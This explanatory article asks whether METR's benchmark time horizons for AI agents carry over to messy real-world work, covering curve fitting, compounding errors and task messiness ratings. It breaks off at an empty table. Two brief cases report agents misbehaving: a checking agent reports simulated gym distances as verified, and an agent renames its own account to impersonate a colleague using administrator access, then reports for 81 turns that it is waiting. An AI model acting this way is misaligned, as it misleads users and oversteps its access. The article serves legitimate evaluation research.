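# Do AI agents' benchmark time horizons carry over to messy real-world work?

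## What a time horizon measures and which work it leaves out

AI agents are language models that act in repeated steps with tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a web browser. One common measure of their ability is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. Task length is the working time a skilled person needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. The longest time horizon on METR's tasks has doubled every few months.

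Those tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software work, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. In much paid work, the goal is vague, the worker has to know the organisation, other people are involved, and it may take weeks to find out whether the result was any good. Forecasts of when agents could take over such work, or AI research itself, often start from METR's trend, so their accuracy depends partly on whether the trend carries over.

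### How METR builds a horizon

A time horizon uses task length as a stand-in for difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, justifies this choice because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the single steps. It also says it is unclear how the rapid rise in capabilities translates into real-world impact.

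Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six are single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-card code takes eight hours. The last seven are eight-hour research problems from another benchmark, RE-Bench.

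METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate where METR has no usable timing. Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, interviewed one of the paper's authors, who explained why failed attempts do not count: people also fail because they get bored, lack one particular tool skill, or want to move on to a task with a likelier bonus. Each agent then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

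p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. For each agent, the fit gives h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

In an invented example, three programmers attempt the same repair to a data pipeline. One finishes in 60 minutes, one finishes in 240, and the third gives up. The task's length is the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes. An agent succeeds in five of ten attempts at this repair, eight of ten at a 30-minute task, and two of ten at an eight-hour task. A curve with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three points. When β = 1, the odds of success are h divided by t, which gives 120/30, or four to one (80%), for the 30-minute task and 120/480, or one to four (20%), for the eight-hour task. The agent therefore has a 50% horizon of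 two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. In the real data, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

### The trend and its error bars

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026, METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

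| Models released | Doubling time in days, first suite | Doubling time in days, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The intervals for single models are wide. For example, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

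In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. When choosing h and β, the software had applied a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve too shallow. For strong models, whose horizons lie near the long end of the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% further out. According to a post by METR, the correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and left Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The post also shows how loosely the data constrain that figure. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, which is better than Opus 4.6 actually did, lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 9 because a steeper curve then fits.

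*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate to eight hours or to twenty. METR posts new measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which since May 2026 has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this task suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an update in November added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

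In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the human completion times that METR uses to set task lengths. METR timed only a few people per task, found them largely through its staff's professional networks, and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. It calculates its error bars as if the resulting task lengths were exact. If every length were wrong by the same factor, all horizons would change by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin argues that the errors are probably uneven, since a real specialist might finish the "long" tasks much sooner but could hardly speed up the short ones.

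The task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite have human timings. But Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's lead author, pointed out for METR in January 2026 that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even errors correlated with length would barely change the long-run doubling time. He conceded that bad estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The evidence for six years of growth on tasks of this kind is therefore solid, but the evidence for the recent speed-up and for any one model's horizon is much weaker.

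### Why the tasks are clean

A METR evaluation has about a thousand runs. A program can score all of them with almost no effort and apply the same rule to every model. People are slower and less consistent. In a small side experiment, Kwa and colleagues had people score agents' code by hand. The programmers who maintained the codebase needed 3.5 minutes per attempt, and outside contractors needed eight. At those rates, scoring a thousand runs would take 58 to 133 hours for each model. The contractors also disagreed a lot, with scores that correlated at 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the maintainers.

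Automatic scoring requires a task's designer to decide in advance what form the answer will take and what counts as success, which settles most of the judgement about what to aim for. Rein gives fiction as an example of work that is hard to score this way, in his interview with Filan, because it is really hard to write code that checks whether a story is good. The suites differ from ordinary work in other ways too. Kwa and colleagues note that no task involves dealing with other agents, that few involve limited resources or penalties for a single mistake, and that the environment mostly stays the same until the agent acts. They also rated their tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. Lee adds that in real workplaces, goals may shift during a project and people may not agree afterwards on whether it went well.

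Time horizons also leave out shared context, which is what an experienced employee knows but the task description does not contain, such as past bugs, the layout of the code and what the organisation cares about. METR times outsiders, so a fair task has to include nearly everything they need. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

In the side experiment on real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. One issue was to add simple comments to ten Python files. It took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never completed it in about 30 attempts. The agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Taken at face value, those ratios would reduce a two-hour horizon to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's work,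 but they come from only four issues.

Kwa's list of caveats for METR includes another problem with automatic scoring, which is that laboratories can train models on any task a program can grade. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Kwa says it is hard to write automatically scored tasks that do not overstate real-world performance at all, because METR would essentially have to build more realistic environments than the laboratories do.

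If this kind of training drives much of the recent progress, horizons could grow faster on scorable tasks than on other work. Rein considers this worry legitimate. He also told Filan that if the training methods are general, developers may find it relatively easy to apply them to a broader range of work, and software would then be the first area to see gains.

### Two common misreadings

A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a human, not how long an agent can work on its own, as readers often assume. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon is a poor guide to how long the agent runs. An agent can also run for a long time without doing a long task. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row still counts as doing one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could have split the work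 between them.

An agent with a 50% horizon of X hours still fails nearly half the time on tasks just shorter than X, so it is also a misreading to think one can hand over any task below that length. Kwa wrote for METR that some tasks, where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The hypothetical agent with the two-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks shorter than about two and a half minutes, assuming the fitted curve still holds at such high success rates. Nobody can check that assumption at present. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, and almost none of them could be faulty.

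Average success rates also don't show which tasks an agent fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent solved about a third every time and never solved another third. Users could safely delegate quite a lot if they could tell the two groups apart beforehand, but otherwise they would have to check everything. A longer horizon doesn't reduce this work in proportion, either. Kwa notes that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes more human work to fix.

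### A delay, a growing gap or a limit

We need evidence on three separate questions about messy work: are time horizons shorter than on benchmarks, do they grow as fast, and do they stop growing at some point?

If agents' horizons are shorter on messy work than on clean tasks by a constant factor, agents reach any given horizon later on messy work. This gap factor is the clean-task horizon divided by the messy-work horizon at the same date and success rate. The delay is how long the horizon takes to grow by that factor. A gap factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at a doubling time of 131 days.

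Slower growth delays long horizons far more than a lower starting point does. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours, or eight doublings) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years to the wait, whereas a doubling time twice as long adds 4.8. The gap factor also keeps rising if messy horizons grow more slowly than clean ones. For example, if clean horizons double every four months and messy ones every eight, the factor doubles every eight months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from laboratories' internal data that the gap is growing.

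A limit would mean that horizons on messy work level off while those on clean tasks keep rising. This is the hardest of the three to test, because the early part of a curve that later flattens looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues write that, without signs of levelling off in their own trend, it is essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau will come. A few observed doublings on messy work would therefore be evidence against a nearby limit, but would not rule out a distant one.

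## What compounding errors predict for clean and messy environments

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong than a short one. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, then

success = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90% of 10-step tasks, half of 69-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks. If its error rate per step halves, from 1% to 0.5%, it can complete half of 138-step tasks. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially as long as the error rate per step halves at regular intervals. By the same arithmetic, time horizons on messy work could trail those on clean tasks by a fixed delay, fall further and further behind, or reach a limit, depending on how messiness affects the errors.

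### A constant failure rate

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so it is more practical to count errors per hour. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, meaning the chance, per hour of equivalent human work, that an agent makes an error it does not repair. If λ stays the same throughout, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This chance falls to one half at t = ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ, which is the 50% horizon. The horizon at any other success rate q is −ln q/λ. The ratio between an agent's horizons at two given success rates doesn't depend on λ, so it is the same for every agent. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of 1 minute 44 seconds.

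Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model to explain METR's data. He pointed out that under a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope but measured in human working time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

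The model doesn't require equal steps. In it, a 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed. The model also explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success, since halving the failure rate λ doubles every horizon. Ord judged that the model's one-parameter curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, though he had not formally compared them. He also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

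### Uneven tasks and high success rates

Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, whereas a constant error rate predicts about a third. Some models are much further from that prediction. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09.

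Part of the discrepancy may come from the fitting. METR fits one two-parameter curve to all task lengths, so an agent that improves on long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without doing any worse on short ones. The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 also flattened the curves. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's older public data with a different procedure and got steeper curves for o3 and GPT-5. Their slopes imply ratios of 0.27 and 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. On the newer data, though, nearly all of Zhao's curves have ratios below a quarter.

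Uneven difficulty would lower the ratio even if the failure rate were constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks in a suite and eight hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at 20 minutes and to 50% at 91 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The harder half lowers the average on short tasks, while the easier half keeps it up on long ones. Ord had noted in a footnote that such a mixture would look like a failure rate that declines during a task.

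Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose second parameter, the shape, lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. A shape of 1 means the rate is constant, and a shape below 1 means it falls. Hamilton found shapes of around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate, because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model.

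Zhao shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Whenever the ratio is below a quarter, the right mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve whether each task's failure rate falls, stays constant or rises as the agent proceeds. Repeated attempts at the same task could help distinguish these cases. If each task has its own constant rate, succeeding in both of two attempts at a t-hour task is as likely as succeeding in one attempt at an equally error-prone 2t-hour task. Double successes are rarer than that if the rate falls and more common if it rises.

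In METR's older data, all five of the strongest models had too many double successes to fit a falling rate. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao counted only tasks that people had been timed on. The result may also simply reflect that difficulty for agents grows faster than human working time. Zhao suggests settling the question by giving agents the same task at several lengths.

These disagreements matter most at very high success rates. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR's suite is too small to show which is right by measuring the 99% horizon directly. A suite with too little variety could miss the type of task that an agent fails in real use. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

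### Errors that an agent repairs

The formula p^n treats every error as fatal, but agents notice some of their mistakes and fix them. If an agent makes errors at a rate of e per hour and repairs a share r of them, the failure rate is

λ = e(1 − r)

An agent that makes one error per hour and repairs 90% of its errors has a 50% horizon of 6.9 hours. If it repairs only half, the horizon is 1.4 hours, even though it makes errors just as often. Small changes have large effects when the repair rate is already high, so going from 98% to 99% doubles the horizon.

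An agent can repair an error only if it notices the error and can undo it. Weak feedback makes errors harder to notice. A programmer can learn from a failing test within seconds that something is wrong, whereas a false assumption in a market forecast may go unnoticed for months. Errors are also harder to undo when the action is irreversible, such as sending an email, than when the agent can edit a file again.

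Suppose an agent that makes one error per hour notices 95% of its errors on clean tasks and can undo all of those. On messy work, it notices 60% and can undo 80% of the ones it notices. Its repair rate then drops from 95% to 48%, and its 50% horizon drops from 14 hours to 80 minutes, a gap factor of about 10.

Whether the gap then stays at 10 depends on where progress comes from. If the agent makes half as many errors, both horizons double and the gap stays the same. But if it learns to notice 97.5% of its errors on clean tasks and improves nowhere else, only the clean horizon doubles, and the gap rises to about 21. Training with automatic checks could widen the gap in this way if it mainly teaches agents to respond to such checks.

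Kwa and colleagues found some direct evidence on how well agents repair their mistakes by reading 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information themselves.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the fatal error in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and programming. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were only simulated but still reported those gyms as verified.

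Noticing a problem didn't help much either. Deviations were flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error, so the problem came back in another form.

These figures don't measure how often agents repair their errors, because the sample contains only failed runs and leaves out those in which agents caught their errors and went on to succeed. Even in several of the failed runs, agents fixed the mistake that human annotators had called decisive, but a different one caused the failure. Anthropic's Claude did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison of its full records with a human annotator's. In the runs where humans had labelled a decisive step, the origin Claude chose was within one step of it 59% of the time.

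Wang and colleagues use another run to show that the number of steps may matter little. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, download it and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and resetting the agent's memory would not have undone either of them.

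Resetting the agents to just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 failures. In most of the others, the plan or the instructions were at fault, so the agents would have made the same error again. Almost none of these runs touched a shared system, so they provide little evidence about irreversible damage, the part of the argument about messy work that most needs it.

### Four ways messiness could act

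(a) Messiness could multiply the failure rate by a factor k. The messy horizon is then ln 2/(kλ), which is always 1/k of the clean one, so messy work lags by log2(k) doublings. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that agents carry out by looking at a screen. With k = 40 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which was METR's first estimate for models released from 2024 on, the lag is 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months.

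(b) It could add failures that better agents don't avoid. A customer may change a requirement without telling anyone, or a colleague may pass on wrong information. If these failures occur at a fixed rate μ, the messy horizon is ln 2/(λ + μ). With μ = 0.1 per hour, an agent with a clean horizon of 40 hours has a messy horizon of 5.9 hours. The messy horizon can't exceed about 6.9 hours at this μ, however good the agent becomes on clean tasks.

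A single measurement isn't enough to tell whether messiness multiplies the error rate or adds to it. In the table below, k is set to 6.8 so that the two possibilities give the same result at a clean horizon of 40 hours.

| Clean 50% horizon | Messy horizon, rate multiplied by 6.8 | Messy horizon, 0.1 per hour added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 10 hours | 1.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
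| 40 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 160 hours | 24 hours | 6.6 hours |

The added error rate μ is hard to detect while agents are weak, because their ordinary errors are much more common. A test on one-hour agents would have shown almost no gap and no sign of the limit. The assumption that μ never falls is strong, though, since a better agent might ask the customer again before starting. If μ falls more slowly than λ, the messy horizon has no limit, but the gap keeps growing and the messy horizon eventually doubles only as fast as μ halves.

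(c) More harmful errors could raise the success rate that users require. If a success gains V and a failure loses L, delegating is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds L/(V + L). A failure that loses 49 times as much as a success gains therefore requires 98% reliability. Under a constant failure rate, the 98% horizon is 1/34 of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length 5.1 doublings later, or 18 months at the same pace as before. If the success curve has Hamilton's shape of 0.6, the delay is 31 months. People can then delegate less of this work, even though the agent is no worse at it than at clean tasks.

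(d) Some tasks could be impossible for the agent at any length, for example because they depend on something nobody wrote down. If a share s of tasks is impossible, success is (1 − s)e^(−λt), which starts at 1 − s rather than at 100%. With s = 0.3, the 50% horizon is about half of what it would otherwise be, and there is no 80% horizon. With s above 0.5, there is no 50% horizon either, and agents would have to learn to do some of the impossible tasks to get one, because making fewer errors on the other tasks wouldn't be enough.

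| Effect of messiness | Gap factor at 50% success | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Multiplies the failure rate | Stays at k | The gap is the same for weak and strong agents |
| (b) Adds a fixed failure rate | Grows with the clean horizon | The gap is small for weak agents and large for strong ones |
| (c) Raises the success rate required | 1 | Agents succeed as often as on clean tasks, but people delegate only shorter ones |
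| (d) Makes some tasks impossible | Constant while s is, or undefined if s is 0.5 or more | Agents fail even very short tasks, on every attempt |

Telling these possibilities apart requires results from several generations of agents on both clean and messy tasks, with lengths from a few minutes upwards and repeated attempts at each task. Horizons also need to be measured at more than one success rate, because if s, the share of impossible tasks, rises above 0.2, there is no 80% horizon even while the 50% horizon keeps doubling. Naam bases his claim of a growing gap on horizons at 80% success. If the claim holds, it counts against a multiplied rate acting alone, but it would not by itself distinguish an added rate from a substantial share of impossible tasks.

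### Where long runs break down

The compounding argument would be stronger if agents' success rates fell as p^n predicts on longer versions of the same task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in steps, either by adding actions that can't be skipped or by joining several small tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a robot simulator.

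Wang and colleagues found that as parts were added to a task, success held up or declined gently at first and then collapsed. If every added part carried the same risk, success would instead drop most at the beginning. At 80% per part, for example, it would go from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%. The collapse came after very few additions on websites and later on operating systems and databases, while success on robot tasks fell steeply almost from the start. In the paper's example, a robot agent reliably moves one block but fails completely when it has to make three moves in a row. Independent errors can't explain this, since an agent with 95% success on one move should manage three moves 86% of the time.

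So the risk per part seems to rise as tasks get longer, perhaps partly because agents lose track of earlier instructions. In one of the paper's cases, a user tells an agent never to touch the payment tables, and much later the agent proposes a change to them, although the instruction is still in its input. Joining tasks also creates extra work, because the agent has to switch between goals and check that work on one hasn't disturbed another. But the paper measures length in subtasks, and human work may grow faster than the number of subtasks. The collapse is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that steps are independent and equally risky than against a constant failure rate per hour of human work.

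The timing of errors also fits a constant error rate poorly. In the failures that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers, the fatal error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. If failures were rare and equally likely at any moment, it would typically occur in the middle. A constant rate would produce the 18% figure only if the tasks were so hard that agents completed about 2% of them. More likely, agents make planning mistakes early and can continue for a long time after the fatal error, like the one waiting for Alex Turner. If much of the risk comes from the plan, lengthening the execution adds less risk than the formula implies.

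Many long runs have no single fatal error. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks in a computer terminal and awarded partial credit for intermediate goals. Of the runs that didn't solve their task, 79% hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. Most of these were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model. About 31% of all runs made practically no progress. Agents seem to have lost time to slow progress, repeated checks and detours, which a failure rate per hour doesn't describe well. But the designers chose the time limit, and some of these runs might have succeeded with more time.

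A smaller group of runs in that benchmark fits the repair argument better. In 14 runs, the agent had earned at least three quarters of the credit when it decided it was done and stopped early. The tasks come with a few simple public checks, but hidden tests determine most of the score. Once the visible errors were gone, the agent had to search for the remaining defects without feedback, and it didn't search enough.

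Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reviewed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and concluded that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not an established law. They report that a run tends either to go fine or to derail badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. In one simulated business, most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. When steps depend on each other this much, an average failure rate is a poor guide to how the next run will go.

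Agents' growing ability to recover from mistakes is also a problem for the argument, because it means r can't be treated as fixed. Human results may show how much agents could still improve. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate had been constant over time, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, although the same pattern would appear if the data mixed stronger and weaker workers.

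The estimate of a fixed delay doesn't depend on a constant failure rate. If messiness shortens all horizons by a factor of k, and progress lengthens them all by a common factor, the delay is log2(k) doublings whatever the shape of the curve. Hamilton's fits to METR's tasks support the assumption about progress, since the shape parameter stayed near 0.6 while the curve stretched to longer tasks with newer models. The 6.9-hour limit is more fragile because it assumes that new sources of failure keep arriving at the same rate throughout a project and that agents never get better at dealing with them.

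## Ratings of task messiness and horizons in other kinds of work

In an early comparison of agents' progress on messy and clean work, Kwa and colleagues (2025) checked whether agents improved more slowly on the messier half of METR's tasks. The models in this comparison and in METR's related tests are now old, so their scores are mainly useful as evidence of how messiness relates to horizons.

### Sixteen signs of a messy task

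Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to be typical of hard real-world work and to affect how well agents do. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

| Feature | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a whole real task, and nobody has simplified it |
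| Limited resource | success depends on rationing something that runs out, such as guesses that count against the score |
| Hard to reset | the agent can't easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | a weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of their working time |
| Changing environment | the surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
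| Unclear causes | it is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a person has to judge part of the result |
| Unstated purpose | a result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unclear scoring | the agent can't be sure what counts, and this makes the best course of action uncertain |
| Exploited weaknesses | an opponent takes advantage of poor moves |
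| No means of checking | the agent gets no ready-made way to test its answer along the way |
| Real-time coordination | the agent has to work with others live or manage several processes at once |
| Self-modification | the agent has to change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | the agent needs information that it couldn't be expected to know beforehand |
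| Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property makes the task much harder |

In the paper's example of unclear causes, an agent must speed up a network of computers that sometimes slows down for reasons the task description doesn't mention. After a slowdown, the agent can't easily tell whether its own last change caused it. The example of an unstated purpose is a request for a good small language model. A model could meet every stated target and still take a minute to produce each fragment of text, which would make it useless.

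METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which would make it messier than any task in the suite.

The messiness score is also crude because it weights every feature equally. An opponent who exploits every mistake adds no more to the score than a missing answer key does. Some features hardly occur in the suite, so the ratings provide little evidence about work that needs a human judge or cooperation with colleagues. The list also omits knowledge of a particular codebase or organisation, although it includes information seeking, which is similar.

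### Lower success, similar progress

Messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, and few short tasks score high for messiness. To separate the two effects, Kwa and colleagues predicted each task's success rate from its length and compared the prediction with the actual rate. On average, each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points, and messiness explained a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.251). The exact size of the penalty is slightly unclear because the paper's graph uses the plain difference between actual and predicted success, while another part of the appendix divides that difference by the prediction. Under the second definition, one point would lower a 50% success rate only to about 46%.

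Under the larger penalty, one more point of messiness would lower a 50% success rate to 42%, and the odds of success from 1 to 0.72. On a fitted curve with β = 1, making the task 1.4 times as long has the same effect. If every further point did the same, the horizon on research papers, which have 9 to 15 points, would be about 7 to 50 times shorter than on METR's average task. If horizons double every 131 days, agents would reach any given horizon on research papers one to two years later than on METR's average task. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that a pattern from tasks with at most 8 points continues far beyond them.

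People on both sides of the debate cite the comparison over time. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner halves. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had solved nothing in the messier half. Kwa and colleagues found no evidence that progress on messier tasks was much slower or had reached a plateau.

Equal gains in success don't imply equal growth in horizons, though. Suppose success rises from 40% to 80% on clean tasks and from 10% to 50% on messy ones. The odds of success grow sixfold on the clean tasks and ninefold on the messy ones. With β = 1, each horizon grows by the same factor as the corresponding odds, so the messy horizon grows faster even though both success rates rise by 40 percentage points. The result rules out a large difference in how quickly agents improved on these tasks, but it doesn't show that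 the two horizons had the same doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues chose features that they thought made tasks harder for the agents of the time. This made a negative relationship likely and probably exaggerates the penalty. They warn that adjustments based on the score may work less well for models released much earlier or later.

Kwa and colleagues also made a single task messier. In the original version, the agent had to search a collection of research files to find out how many tasks the best agent had completed "according to the AR report". The new version replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and no longer named the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The report was actually called the "ARA report", so in the original version o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without the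 name, it searched more broadly. The two versions had only about a hundred runs between them, so the improvement may be partly chance. Still, the case shows that a change can make work much harder for people without doing the same for agents.

### What should have been the headline

Witkin considers the low success rates the important result. No model in the graph he reproduces had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. METR accepts that messiness captures some of what separates its tasks from hard real-world work, so Witkin argues that this graph should have been the main result, and that the benchmark would then never have had the influence it did.

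However, a success rate for half a suite is hard to interpret because it depends on how long the tasks are. The messier half contains longer tasks, so it would score lower even if messiness had no effect. On messy tasks of less than an hour, success had risen by 40 percentage points by May 2025, so it must have been at least 40%. A time horizon accounts for task length, which a headline of "below 30%" would not have done.

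In his January 2026 reply to critics for METR, Thomas Kwa lists messiness among the ways the benchmarks differ from real work. But he considers the long-run rate of growth, and the date when agents would reach a one-month horizon, much more important than any single model's horizon. If agents improve at the same rate on messy and clean tasks, their low success on messy tasks in 2025 means that progress on those tasks lags by a fixed time, as in the model where messiness multiplies the failure rate. Witkin's figure then affects the length of that lag.

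The suite's range of messiness is too narrow to settle the argument. Witkin calls the messier half the most realistic one, but real research would score higher for messiness than any task in it, so the success rate on real work could have been well below 30%. The reply about slopes has the same weakness, because equal progress on tasks with a few messy features and tasks with slightly more is only weak evidence of equal progress on tasks with twelve such features.

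The agents were also too weak to show whether messiness adds a fixed number of failures per hour. If failure rates are constant, an extra 0.1 failures per hour would have cut o3's horizon only from 110 minutes to 87, and METR could easily have missed that difference. The same increase would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 4.4. Repeating the comparison with 2026 models would therefore be much more informative than the original, which ends in May 2025.

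Messiness still affects the accuracy of METR's figures for newer models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that tasks of a given length may happen to be messier or cleaner than others, which influences the results a lot because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

Witkin also suspects that models had already seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's 2025 suite. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would raise success on only some tasks. They could also make agents look better at messy tasks than they are, because a task taken from a real problem gets a point for messiness and may be more likely to have a published solution.

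### Whose hours a horizon counts

Kwa and colleagues took issues from a private METR repository, so models couldn't have memorised them. Staff needed these issues fixed, and nobody had written them for a benchmark or filtered them so that a program could score them. The code's maintainers graded each attempt as they would a colleague's. An attempt scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

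The table shows the times and average scores. One of the five issues contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it.

| Work | Maintainer | Contractor (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
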